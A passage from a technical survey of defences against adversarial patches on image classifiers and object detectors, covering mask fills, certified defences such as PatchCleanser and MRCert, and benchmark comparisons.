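Part of the rise in SmIoU occurs because the same border error is a smaller share of a larger patch. If a mask extends 5 pixels too far on every side, its IoU is 0.44 for a square patch 20 pixels wide and 0.83 for one 100 pixels wide. A higher IoU on large patches is therefore weak evidence that a defence draws their borders more accurately.

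The fall in AP has two likely causes. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels, and it hides more of the person even after the defence has removed the pattern. The second cause limits how much any mask can recover, as the NutNet paper showed by replacing patches with plain grey squares. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison by testing the victim models on images repaired with the true mask. On everyday photographs with patches covering 2% of the image, accuracy fell from 81.6% for clean images to 81.4%. On aerial photographs with 9% covered, it fell from 92.9% to 87.8%. Patch size may not explain the whole difference, because the kind of image also differs.

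The position of the patch matters as much as its area. Xu and colleagues list heavy occlusion among PatchZero's common failures. A patch on the main object can cause an error even if the mask is correct. *PatchGuard* (2020) illustrates the extreme case with a block of 96 by 96 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. The block takes up only 18% of the image but can cover the entire object to be classified.

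## What should replace the removed region?

A defence can fill the masked region with anything from a single flat colour to new content generated by a diffusion model. In the largest comparison, the choice of fill made little difference to whether detectors found people again. It matters more when a patch makes a detector report a false object, or when someone keeps the repaired image as a record.

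### Flat colours, blends and generated content

Black is the most common fill. Jing and colleagues chose it for PAD, arguing that a defence that locates the patch accurately only has to cancel the patch's effect. NutNet uses a mid-grey (128 in all three colour channels), and PatchZero uses the dataset's average colour.

Many networks subtract the dataset's average colour from every pixel before doing anything else. If the average in one channel is 115, a pixel filled with the average becomes 0, a grey one (128) becomes 13 and a black one becomes −115. A black fill is therefore a strong input to such a network rather than a neutral one.

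Jedi fills the region from its edge inwards, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of known pixels within a certain radius. If three known neighbours have values of 120, 100 and 90 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new pixel gets 60 + 30 + 18 = 108. Further in, the sums use pixels that were filled earlier, so the middle of a large region becomes a smooth blur. This is adequate for a plain shirt but not for the middle of a speed limit sign, where the digits are.

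Generative models can add detail that a blend can't. DIFFender and DisPatch use diffusion models, and Jujutsu uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. Chen and colleagues argue that masking alone isn't enough for a classifier, because the patch may have overwritten features the classifier needs.

The GAN can't recover the features the patch covered, because the camera never recorded them. It can only fill the region with something that fits the surroundings, which may still help a classifier that has seldom seen pictures with holes in them. The repaired image can also help catch false alarms, such as when Jujutsu flagged a clean photograph of a Chihuahua. If the classifier gives the original and repaired images the same label, the program can drop the alarm.

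### Keeping part of the detail

ODDR leaves a simplified version of the region in place. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of pixel values as a sum of layers, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and ranks the layers by strength. Keeping only the strongest layers preserves the main structure of the region and discards much of its fine detail. In symbols, the simplified region is

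$$M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

where $u_i$ is the column, $v_i^T$ the row and $\sigma_i$ the strength (the singular value) of layer $i$, and $k$ is the number of layers kept. ODDR does this separately for each colour channel.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep 70% to 85% of the information, which they estimate from the proportion of the singular values. For example, if a region has singular values of 60, 25, 10 and 5, the two strongest layers account for 85% of their sum, so ODDR would keep those two and drop the rest.

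This limits the harm of an oversized mask because ordinary background often needs few layers. If every row of pixels at the edge of a door has the values 120, 120, 40, 40, a single layer reproduces the area exactly. A noisy patch needs nearly all its layers. If a square mask 80 pixels wide covers a square patch 60 pixels wide, a flat fill deletes all 2,800 background pixels under the mask. ODDR keeps an approximation of them, which is inexact because the layers describe the patch and the background together.

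The same property may also be a weakness, because a high-contrast patch that fills most of the mask will dominate the strongest layers, so its broad shapes survive. The published results don't show naturalistic patches benefiting from this, even though they rely on recognisable shapes. On INRIA-Person, ODDR undid 44% of successful attacks with the conspicuous patch of Thys and colleagues and 47% with a naturalistic one. On the indoor CASIA images, it undid 61% and 90% respectively.

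Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried filling the mask with its lowest, highest or average pixel value. Dimension reduction, their name for dropping the weaker layers, did up to 15% better in image classification. They attribute this to the information it preserves, especially where ODDR has marked a clean area by mistake. They give no such comparison for object detection.

Simplifying an image works much less well without first locating the patch. Under an attack that chooses both the pattern and its position for each image, the Swin-V2 classifier was 69.8% accurate with no defence. Accuracy fell to 58.9% with an earlier defence that used dimension reduction alone, and rose to 81.8% with ODDR, which locates the patch first. Losing detail in the rest of the picture evidently reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

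### Does the choice of fill matter?

Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences with black, grey and inpainted fills. Black did better than grey. Inpainting helped only some defences, and overall the fill mattered much less than the defence that made the mask. They conclude that slow, pixel-perfect restoration is unnecessary because the aim is to remove the patch, not to recover the original pixels.

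In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues replaced LGS's smoothing with the common fills, because many attacks already produce smooth patches that further smoothing would not remove. They also turned Ad-YOLO's patch detections into masks and filled the masked regions. The scores for these two methods therefore depend on both how well they locate patches and a fill that their designers did not choose.

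Ma and colleagues seem to contradict the conclusion that a flat colour is good enough. They show three of APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, one for each detector. PAD found the patch in all three and painted it black, but Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported an object at the black region. The photographs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens.

The two findings are compatible because the attacks have different goals. The patches in the benchmark's main tests hide people, and the score is the AP for "person". If a detector finds the person again but also labels the black square on his chest as a book, the extra label doesn't affect that score. APRICOT's patches create false objects, so if the detector draws a box around the black square, a false object remains, though perhaps with a different label.

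Zheng and colleagues tested one creating attack, in which detectors mistake patches for people. PAD's black fill and NutNet's grey fill both reduced the AP for these false people to 0 on all six detectors, from as much as 35.43 without a defence. But this score covers only "person" detections, so the defence would still get a perfect score if a detector labelled the black fill "book".

The success rates that Ma and colleagues measured on all 873 APRICOT test photographs are better evidence than their examples. Averaged over the three detectors, the rates in per cent were:

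| Defence | Fill | Targeted (attacker's label) | Untargeted (any label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| PAD | Black | 1.7 | 33.8 |
| Jedi | Blend from the edge | 3.3 | 33.7 |
| NutNet | Grey | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| DisPatch | Diffusion model | 1.3 | 24.8 |

PAD removed about four fifths of the targeted successes but only a fifth of the untargeted ones. If most of the remaining detections came from patches that PAD had missed, both rates should have fallen by a similar proportion. More likely, PAD usually destroyed the pattern but left something that still looked like an object. SAC, which also blanks out the patch, raised the untargeted success rate on one detector, SSD, from 31.5% to 43.7%, an increase of more than 100 photographs.

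A defence may not need a diffusion model to avoid this, because NutNet's grey squares left almost the same untargeted rate as DisPatch's generated content. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the fill, because each defence also made its own masks. Jedi's row is especially weak evidence about blending, because Jing and colleagues found that Jedi did not locate APRICOT's patches. Testing all the fills with APRICOT's hand-drawn masks would show how much the choice of fill matters.

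### A repair test on infrared images

In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (April 2026) measured how much knowing the patch's location improves a repair. They adapted vision-language models, which can label an image, describe it or answer questions about it, to infrared images and then attacked them. They used the same pattern of connected curves, a quarter of the person's height, on every image.

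The defence tests covered only labelling. Hu and colleagues used infrared images synthesised from COCO's ordinary photographs, and counted an attack as successful if the model chose any of 79 other categories over "person". For the repair they used a method from Hayes (2018), who treats the patch as a watermark the attacker has put on the picture. In one version the program had to find the patch itself, and in the other it was given the location. Hu and colleagues also retrained the model on images containing the patch. The last column converts the rates into images out of 300.

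| Condition | Attack success (%) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.33 | 283 |
| Repair, location unknown | 45.33 | 136 |
| Repair, location known | 24.67 | 74 |
| Retrained model, original patch | 15.33 | 46 |
| Retrained model, patch optimised again | 78.00 | 234 |

Knowing the location saved another 62 images. *Blind Visual Motif Removal from a Single Image* (2019), a paper on removing logos and similar marks, reports more generally that inpainting gets worse whenever the program must find the missing pixels itself.

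Even with the location known, the model mislabelled a quarter of the images. The fill may have caused some of these errors, and the hiding of the person's torso others. Testing a plain square of the same size would have helped to separate the two causes, as it did in the NutNet study, but Hu and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't report how often the repair makes the model mislabel a clean image.

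Retraining appears to work better than repair against a patch that was not optimised for the retrained model, with the attack succeeding 15.33% of the time. When the researchers optimised the patch against the retrained model, its success rate rose to 78.00%, which shows that the model had mostly learned to resist one particular pattern. They did not optimise a patch against the repair, so the two repair results should be compared with the 15.33%.

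These results may not carry over to other models or to real cameras. The main model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, was the most vulnerable of the four tested. The same attack method succeeded 34% to 62% of the time on the other three. The researchers also filmed a person wearing the patch with an infrared camera, from about 6 to 13 metres away. The attack succeeded in 71% of the sampled frames indoors and 74% outdoors, but they report no defence tests on this footage.

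### A correct output is not a correct picture

Hayes says a defence aims to remove the watermark "or at least render it as safe to the target model". Removing it and making it safe are different tasks. Covering a patch on someone's shirt with a black square can let a detector find the person again, but it doesn't show the shirt behind the patch. Chen and Wei, whose network redraws traffic signs, make separate claims about the accuracy it restores and the quality of its pictures.

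Every fill except a flat colour also produces pixels that a viewer could mistake for what the camera recorded. A diffusion model may leave out something real or add something plausible that wasn't there. When Ma and colleagues ran DisPatch with large grid cells, the regenerated picture showed visible damage to a person's head and feet and to a snowboard. The process is also random, so a second run can draw something different. Ma and colleagues averaged their scores over three runs for this reason, but averaging can't settle differences in content, such as what a person was carrying.

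An attacker may be able to choose what the model draws. *Markpainting* (2021) describes small changes to a picture's pixels that make inpainting programs fill a marked region with something resembling a chosen target. One altered picture worked on six programs. The attack requires access to the image file, and the paper doesn't deal with printed patches. Ma and colleagues mention another route, which is to hide a trigger in a diffusion model that the defender gets from an untrusted source.

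This matters little if the program uses the repaired image once and then deletes it, but it matters a great deal if investigators run DisPatch on recorded surveillance video, as Ma and colleagues propose, to look for a suspect when the detector's results are unreliable. A detection in a repaired frame is a good reason to look at the original, but the repaired frame is poor evidence of what was behind the patch because the model generated those pixels.

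An operator who needs a record should keep the original image and the mask with any repaired version. If only one repaired version can be kept, a flat colour is the safest fill because anyone can see that the region is missing.

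## When can the result of masking be guaranteed?

For many photographs, a defender can prove that a classifier will give the right label whatever the attacker prints on the patch. The proof holds only if the patches stay within a size and number the defender sets in advance, and the classifier has to process many masked copies of the image. Guarantees for object detectors cover less, and they do not hold when several people in the picture wear patches.

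Most of the defences described so far have no such proof. SAC has a theorem about its completed mask, but it applies only if the segmenter's error stays below a limit, which nobody can guarantee for a new patch.

### Recovery and detection

A square patch 32 pixels wide can occupy 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch contains 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so no test can try every patch. A certified defence needs an argument that covers every possible patch in every position.

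Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of all images an attacker can make by adding an allowed patch to the clean image $x$, and let $D$ be the classifier together with its defence. Certified recovery means that

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

where $y$ is the right label. Certified detection is weaker, because $D(x')$ may be either $y$ or an alert.

It is easier to prove that an attack will be detected, but an attacker who can't force a wrong label may still be able to trigger an alert on every image. *PatchCleanser* points out that this matters in a driverless car, where nobody can take over.

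Both kinds of certificate apply only to a particular image. Researchers check the conditions on labelled test photographs and report the share that pass, called the certified accuracy. The guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, so a naturalistic patch has no advantage over a garish one of the same size.

### PatchGuard limits what a patch can touch

A classifier computes features for many places in the image and combines them into one answer. The area of the image that can influence a feature is its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, this field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual input image, so even a small patch can influence most of the features. *PatchGuard* reports that ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs tested when a patch covered 3% of the pixels.

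PatchGuard therefore uses networks with small receptive fields. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring fields $s$ pixels apart, the patch can touch at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each axis. With a patch of 32 pixels, a field of 33 and a spacing of 8, that is 8 features, or 64 in both directions. An image 224 pixels wide has about 576 features at this spacing, so at least 89% of them are free of the patch's influence.

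To change the answer with so few features, the attacker usually has to give them abnormally large values. PatchGuard finds and masks these values before combining the features. Values low enough to escape the mask may be too low to change the answer. For each certified image, the proof checks that neither large nor small values can change it.

But a network with small receptive fields can't easily relate distant parts of an object. With a patch covering 2% of the image, the better of PatchGuard's two versions had a certified accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet. It classified 54.6% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary ResNet.

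*PatchGuard++* only detects attacks. It computes the features once, then slides a mask over them and repeats only the final classification step at each position. It raises an alert if a masked result has a different label from the unmasked result and a confidence above a threshold.

For a certified image, every masked prediction on the clean photograph is correct, with confidence above the threshold. After an attack, the mask that hides all the affected features still gives the same confident, correct prediction. If the patch has changed the unmasked label, that label differs from the masked one and the program raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.5, PatchGuard++ reached a certified accuracy of 39.0% and a clean accuracy of 60.9% on ImageNet. Part of its lead over PatchGuard comes from its weaker guarantee, which under attack promises only a correct label or an alert.

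### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser masks pixels instead of features, so it works with any classifier. It needs a set of masks with the covering property, meaning that wherever an allowed patch lies, at least one mask hides all of it.

Moving a square mask across the image in equal steps produces such a set. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions per axis, the step $s$ and the mask's side $m$ are

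$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the step is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask's side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which gives 36 masks. The last step is shorter so that the last mask ends at the image's edge. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so it just fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second.

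At least one of the 36 masked copies is therefore free of adversarial pixels, but the defender doesn't know which. A majority vote would be unsafe because, with these settings, only one mask hides the whole patch in about 95% of the possible patch positions, so the attacker might win the vote by 35 to 1.

PatchCleanser decides as follows:

1. It classifies all 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label.
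2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results match, it returns their label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign causes 35 masked copies to be classified as "speed limit" and one as "stop". PatchCleanser adds the second masks to the "stop" copy. If that copy's first mask has removed the patch, the second masks only hide more of a clean sign, and the label should stay "stop" all 36 times. PatchCleanser then returns "stop" despite the 35 copies classified as "speed limit".

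Besides the covering property, the proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. The attacker may then add any allowed patch.

- A wrong label can't win in step 1. At least one mask hides the patch, and that copy gets the right label, so the 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong label can't win in step 2 either. Whichever copy PatchCleanser tests, one of the second masks hides the patch. What remains is the clean image under two masks, which gets the right label and breaks any agreement on a wrong one.
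- Nor can it win in step 3. If the most common label were wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch would be in the minority. All its second-round results would be right, so PatchCleanser would already have returned its label in step 2.

PatchCleanser always returns a label, so a guarantee requires that label to be correct. The argument does not depend on how the attacker made the patch or what he knows about the defence.

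Certifying a test photograph requires checking 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks. With a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image, 62.1% of ImageNet photographs passed. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same type of classifier without a defence.

### What the guarantee costs

Each mask in the example hides 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the image, to remove a patch that covers 2.0%. A pair of masks can hide up to 16.3%, and the classifier has to label the image correctly under every pair. PatchCleanser therefore hides far more of the image than minimal cleaning would, but it doesn't have to find the patch.

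More masks allow each mask to be smaller. The formulas give these values for the same image and patch:

| Positions per axis | Masks | Mask side (pixels) | Image hidden by one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 32.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 12.8% |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 8.2% |
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | 2.0% |

The last row has no wasted area, but the classifier would have to run 37,249 times in the first round alone. *PatchCleanser* reports tests with 4 to 36 masks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds per image and certified 44.3% of the photographs, while the most accurate took 672 milliseconds and certified 62.2%.

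Cautiously assuming a larger patch also lowers certified accuracy. It fell to 46.1% when the designers planned for a patch 64 pixels wide, and it would be the same if the actual patch were only 32 pixels wide, because the check depends on the masks, not on the actual patch.

Underestimating the patch size is worse. If the masks are made for 32 pixels and the patch is 40 pixels wide, no mask fully hides it in about a third of its possible positions, and the proof no longer applies. In the camera example used earlier, a 40 cm board spans 48 pixels at 3 metres and 96 pixels at 1.5 metres, so an attacker may exceed the limit just by walking closer. Projected light can also exceed it if stray light changes pixels outside the planned area.

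Other shapes and additional patches need more masks. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's area, including thin strips across the whole picture, the defence combined masks for six shapes. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of 1%. For the same total area, it was 45.8% with two square patches of 1% each and 63.2% with one of 2%. With two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks. A set of 36 masks gives 82,251 combinations, counting those that repeat a mask, compared with 666 pairs for one patch.

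A speed limit sign may fail the two-mask condition even without a patch, because a mask can hide the one digit that matters.

### Does CertMask need fewer masks?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds with one, planned so that several masks ($k$) cover each possible patch position. If all masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

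The amount of work grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask's set is larger. For a patch covering 2% of the image, the researchers used masks 48 pixels wide and planned for three overlapping masks horizontally and two vertically, so $k = 6$. A 48-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch only when the patch's centre lies in an area 16 pixels wide. By their formula, the number of masks is

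$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

CertMask has to classify all 1,176 copies even when the image is clean. PatchCleanser classifies only 36 copies when their predictions agree, and at most 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 when they don't. At this setting, CertMask therefore classifies at most about 9% fewer copies than PatchCleanser, and it is much slower on most clean images.

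Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and its reported clean accuracy is 84.5%. Its smaller masks could explain part of the gain, since each hides 4.6% of the image instead of 8.2%.

However, the paper's theorems are about coverage, and none proves that the decision rule returns the right label. Suppose exactly six masks hide the patch and their copies get the label "stop". The attacker might design the patch so that a seventh copy, with the patch only partly hidden, also gets "stop", while the other 1,169 get "speed limit". No label then appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "speed limit". Whether such a patch exists depends on the classifier, but a certificate has to rule it out.

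Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they certified each image with CertMask. Their 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports, an earlier defence with one round of masks, achieved in *PatchCleanser*'s tests. Minority Reports certifies only detection. CertMask's check may also have covered only single masks, which would explain the similar figures, but this is a guess. Until the missing certification step is available, CertMask's 13-point gain is weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's lower figure.

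### Images that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean photograph and its correct label, and a camera in use supplies neither. Using the classifier's own output as the label, and requiring every pair of masks to leave it unchanged, fails when a patch has changed the label of a certified photograph, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. In that case, PatchCleanser may still return the correct label but can't certify it.

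*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this. Its program, also called MRCert, tries to prove that its label would stay the same for every image that differs from the input by one allowed patch. If the input carries one such patch, the clean view of the same scene is among those images, so if the proof succeeds, the label is the same as it would have been without the patch.

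The proof has to allow for two patches, the one already in the image and any second one, so MRCert uses more masks:

- If no pair of masks changes the input's label, MRCert returns that label. It adds a certificate if no combination of three masks changes it.
- Otherwise, it looks for a first mask after which no pair of further masks makes a difference, and returns the label under that mask. It adds a certificate if it finds a first mask after which no combination of three further masks makes a difference.
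- If it finds no such mask, it repeats the search with two masks in place of the first one. It may return a label in this way, but never a certificate.

The researchers attacked 500 photographs from each of three collections. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and ImageNette and CIFAR-10 have ten each. Among the patched images that the undefended classifier got wrong, the share for which MRCert returned the right label with a certificate was, in per cent:

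| Images | Patch 16 pixels wide | Patch 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 24.8 |
| ImageNette | 88.1 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, scored 0 in every case, as expected from the argument above. But it returned the right label more often than MRCert did. With 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, it classified 62.2% of the patched images correctly, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. It also certified more clean photographs, 53.4% compared with 39.5%.

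A stricter measure counts a clean photograph only if MRCert would also certify every version of it with one allowed patch. For 32-pixel patches, 15.6% of ImageNet photographs met this standard. On one graphics card, the certification checks took 34 hours for the 50,000 validation photographs, or about 2.4 seconds each.

An MRCert certificate proves only that the patch hasn't changed the label, so if the classifier misreads the clean sign, the program may certify the misreading. The proof also assumes that the input has at most one patch, which a user can't confirm from the certificate.

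### Object detectors

A guarantee for a detector applies to individual objects, because one person in a picture may pass the certification check while another doesn't. DetectorGuard offers certified detection by comparing the detector's boxes with a separate map of where objects seem to be. If an object passes the check, a patch allowed by the threat model can't hide it without setting off an alarm.

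ObjectSeeker tries to recover objects that a patch hides from the detector. It divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one side of a line at a time and runs the detector on each version. It then combines the new boxes with those from the original image. If a patch on a man's left side hides him, a version without that side may still show enough of him for the detector to find him. An object passes the certification check if, for every allowed patch position, some masked version removes the patch and still produces a good enough box.

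ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only hiding attacks, not patches that make the detector report a false object. Ma and colleagues left ObjectSeeker out of their APRICOT tests for this reason.

Ma and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker needs no prior knowledge of the patch's shape, size or location, while Zheng and colleagues write that it requires explicit limits on the number and size of patches. Both can be true, because one can draw the lines without knowing the patch's size but needs a limit to prove that one of the masked versions removes the patch.

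### Several patches in one picture

Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the INRIA-Person test images, so most images had more than one. The AP scores for Faster R-CNN, in per cent, were:

| Image | No defence | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 88.6 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 51.0 | 18.4 |
| Naturalistic patch | 71.3 | 27.4 |
| Clothing texture | 59.8 | 54.7 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to ObjectSeeker's assumption of a single patch. That assumption explains why the guarantee no longer applies, but not why the detector did worse with the defence than without it. False boxes can't be the only cause, because average recall under the first patch also fell, from 54.6% to 15.2%.

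The results of Zheng and colleagues make the explanation less convincing. They used T-SEA patches and compared certified with other defences, with one or two patches per image. A selection of their AP scores is:

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 | 83.57 |
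| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 | 70.04 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 67.35 | 65.62 |

Here a second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by less than half a point, and ObjectSeeker still helped a great deal. Zheng and colleagues may have set it up for two patches, since they note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, and they give no result for three. The two teams probably ran it differently in other ways. Ma and colleagues call it inapplicable to YOLOv3, one of the two detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested it on.

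DetectorGuard's scores are hard to interpret because an alarm doesn't add any boxes. They depend on how the researchers counted the alarms.

### Average scores and worst cases

In the one-patch test on YOLOv3, NutNet scored 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker. This is good evidence that NutNet is more useful against T-SEA patches, but it doesn't show which defence would do better against the most damaging patch. For a classifier and a fixed set of photographs, the relation is

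$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst allowed attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under one tested attack}$$

A test with one attack gives only an upper limit, because another patch might do more damage. A certificate gives a lower limit. PatchCleanser's worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, for example, lies somewhere between the certified 62.1% and the 83.9% it achieves on clean images. (A "patch" that leaves every pixel unchanged is also allowed, so the worst case can't be better than the clean result.)

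The same distinction applies to detectors. NutNet has an AP of 87.42, but no proof limits how far that score could fall. ObjectSeeker does have a guarantee, but its AP of 69.16 doesn't measure it. Unlike the share of certified objects, AP also penalises false boxes, so a defence can protect every certified person and still lose points for reporting people who aren't there.

A fair comparison of worst cases would need the share of people that ObjectSeeker certifies in the same images, and NutNet's score against patches designed to defeat NutNet. Zheng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the certified share, and its T-SEA patches were designed to fool the detector, not the defence.

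## How do the defences compare when tested alike?

No defence wins every comparison. In the largest one, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard finished within a point of one another. In another team's test, DisPatch did best and NutNet did worse than Jedi. The tests with printed patches are too small to rank the defences. The defences differ much more clearly in speed, taking from a fraction of a second to half a minute or more per image.

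### Nine defences on eleven detectors

Zheng and colleagues ran nine defences against the same pasted hiding patches on eleven detectors. The table gives the AP for people. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of attack and detector, and the last column comes from their tests on images without patches.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Worst case | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
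| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

DIFFender's last place is provisional, because the team tested a partly rebuilt version.

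The order of the top three depends on the detector. NAPGuard scored highest on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, NutNet (63.66) and DIFFender (56.53) scored below the undefended detector (65.14). The patches were weakest against YOLOv7, so there was less to recover, and both defences lowered its score on clean images by more than 8 points. Leaving YOLOv7 out would widen NutNet's lead over PAD from 0.4 to 1.7 points.

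Eight of the nine defences did worst on the transformer-based DDETR, whose mean AP under attack was 4.56 without a defence, while PAD did worst on CenterNet. The worst-case column overstates the performance of SAC and Ad-YOLO because it seems to leave out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, patches that the researchers made for only one or two detectors. Under those patches, SAC scored 4.17 and Ad-YOLO 8.19.

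The clean scores deserve more weight than their small differences suggest, because most cameras rarely see a patch. Let $q$ be the share of images that contain one. If we treat the score on a mixed set as a weighted average, which is only roughly true of AP, NutNet beats NAPGuard when

$$q\,(76.53 - 75.94) > (1-q)\,(92.68 - 89.41)$$

This requires $q$ to exceed 0.85. By the same calculation, LGS is better than no defence only if at least 13% of images contain a patch. The threshold is 7% for NutNet, 3% for PAD and less than 0.1% for NAPGuard.

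An operator may give attacked images more weight than clean ones because a hidden intruder matters far more than a missed passer-by. Even if each attacked image counts a hundred times as much, NutNet overtakes NAPGuard only when about 5% of images contain a patch. The best argument for NutNet is that its worst-case result is 9 points higher than NAPGuard's, which matters because an attacker can choose the patch that works best.

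### A different order from another team

Ma and colleagues compared DisPatch with five other defences on three detectors, using a conspicuous patch, a naturalistic patch and a clothing texture. Their attacks were weaker on average than the benchmark's, so the raw scores are hard to compare. The table also gives the share of the lost AP that each defence recovered, calculated as (defended − undefended) / (clean − undefended).

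| Defence | AP, Zheng and colleagues | Loss recovered | AP, Ma and colleagues | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 68.6 | – |
| DisPatch | – | – | 89.3 | 82% |
| PAD | 76.12 | 73% | 87.2 | 74% |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 45% | 83.4 | 58% |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 74% | 81.2 | 50% |
| SAC | 60.88 | 49% | 70.1 | 6% |

PAD recovered nearly the same share in both studies, while NutNet and SAC did far worse in the second. DisPatch ranked above PAD, but PAD had the higher average recall (68.1% against 66.7%), and both PAD and Jedi had a slightly higher mean AP than DisPatch on clothing textures.

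Patch size probably explains part of the change in ranking. Ma and colleagues found PAD slightly ahead of NutNet on YOLOv3 at their standard patch size. When they enlarged the patch, PAD fell behind, while NutNet and DisPatch kept AP above 60% even at a size that left the undefended detector below 10%. Undefended detectors scored much lower in the benchmark, which suggests that its patches were larger or stronger. Such patches would favour NutNet.

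The mix of attacks also matters. Naturalistic patches make up a third of the second comparison and two of the eight attacks that the benchmark team made for every detector. NutNet is weak against these patches, with a mean AP of 79.8% in Ma and colleagues' test, compared with 86.9% for PAD.

But the choice of attack can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used the same method for the clothing texture. In the benchmark, NutNet raised AP under that texture from 44.41 to 80.16, the best result of the six defences with published figures. In the other study it raised Faster R-CNN's AP only from 59.8 to 68.6.

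The detectors and images also differ. Without a defence, the transformer-based DETR was the most robust of the three detectors Ma and colleagues tested, with a mean AP of about 80% under attack, whereas DDETR was the most vulnerable of the eleven Zheng and colleagues tested. NutNet lowered AP by 3.3 points on the benchmark's clean images, a mixture of INRIA-Person and COCO, but slightly raised it in the test on INRIA-Person alone. COCO's scenes are more varied, which may give NutNet more ordinary background to mistake for a patch.

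### The same test, run twice

Two of the teams came close to running the same experiment. Jing and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both put a patch of the type designed by Thys and colleagues on people in the INRIA-Person test images, and both used a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. Their AP scores, in per cent, were:

| Condition | Jing and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 96.13 | 96.3 |
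| Patch, no defence | 50.37 | 51.0 |
| SAC | 80.70 | 59.7 |
| Jedi | 61.40 | 84.2 |
| PAD | 84.55 | 91.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 49.67 | 18.4 |

The two studies agree to within a point on the first two rows, but they rank SAC and Jedi differently. SAC outperforms Jedi by 19 points in one study and trails it by 24 in the other.

The patterns were probably different, since Ma and colleagues optimised theirs afresh for Faster R-CNN. The way each team ran its rivals' programs may matter as much. SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by 2.1 points in Ma and colleagues' test, but not at all in the other two studies. Ma and colleagues' copy of SAC seems to have marked more clean background as patch, perhaps because the image size or settings differed. Jedi's result is harder to explain, because it did poorly even though Jing and colleagues adjusted its settings for some patches.

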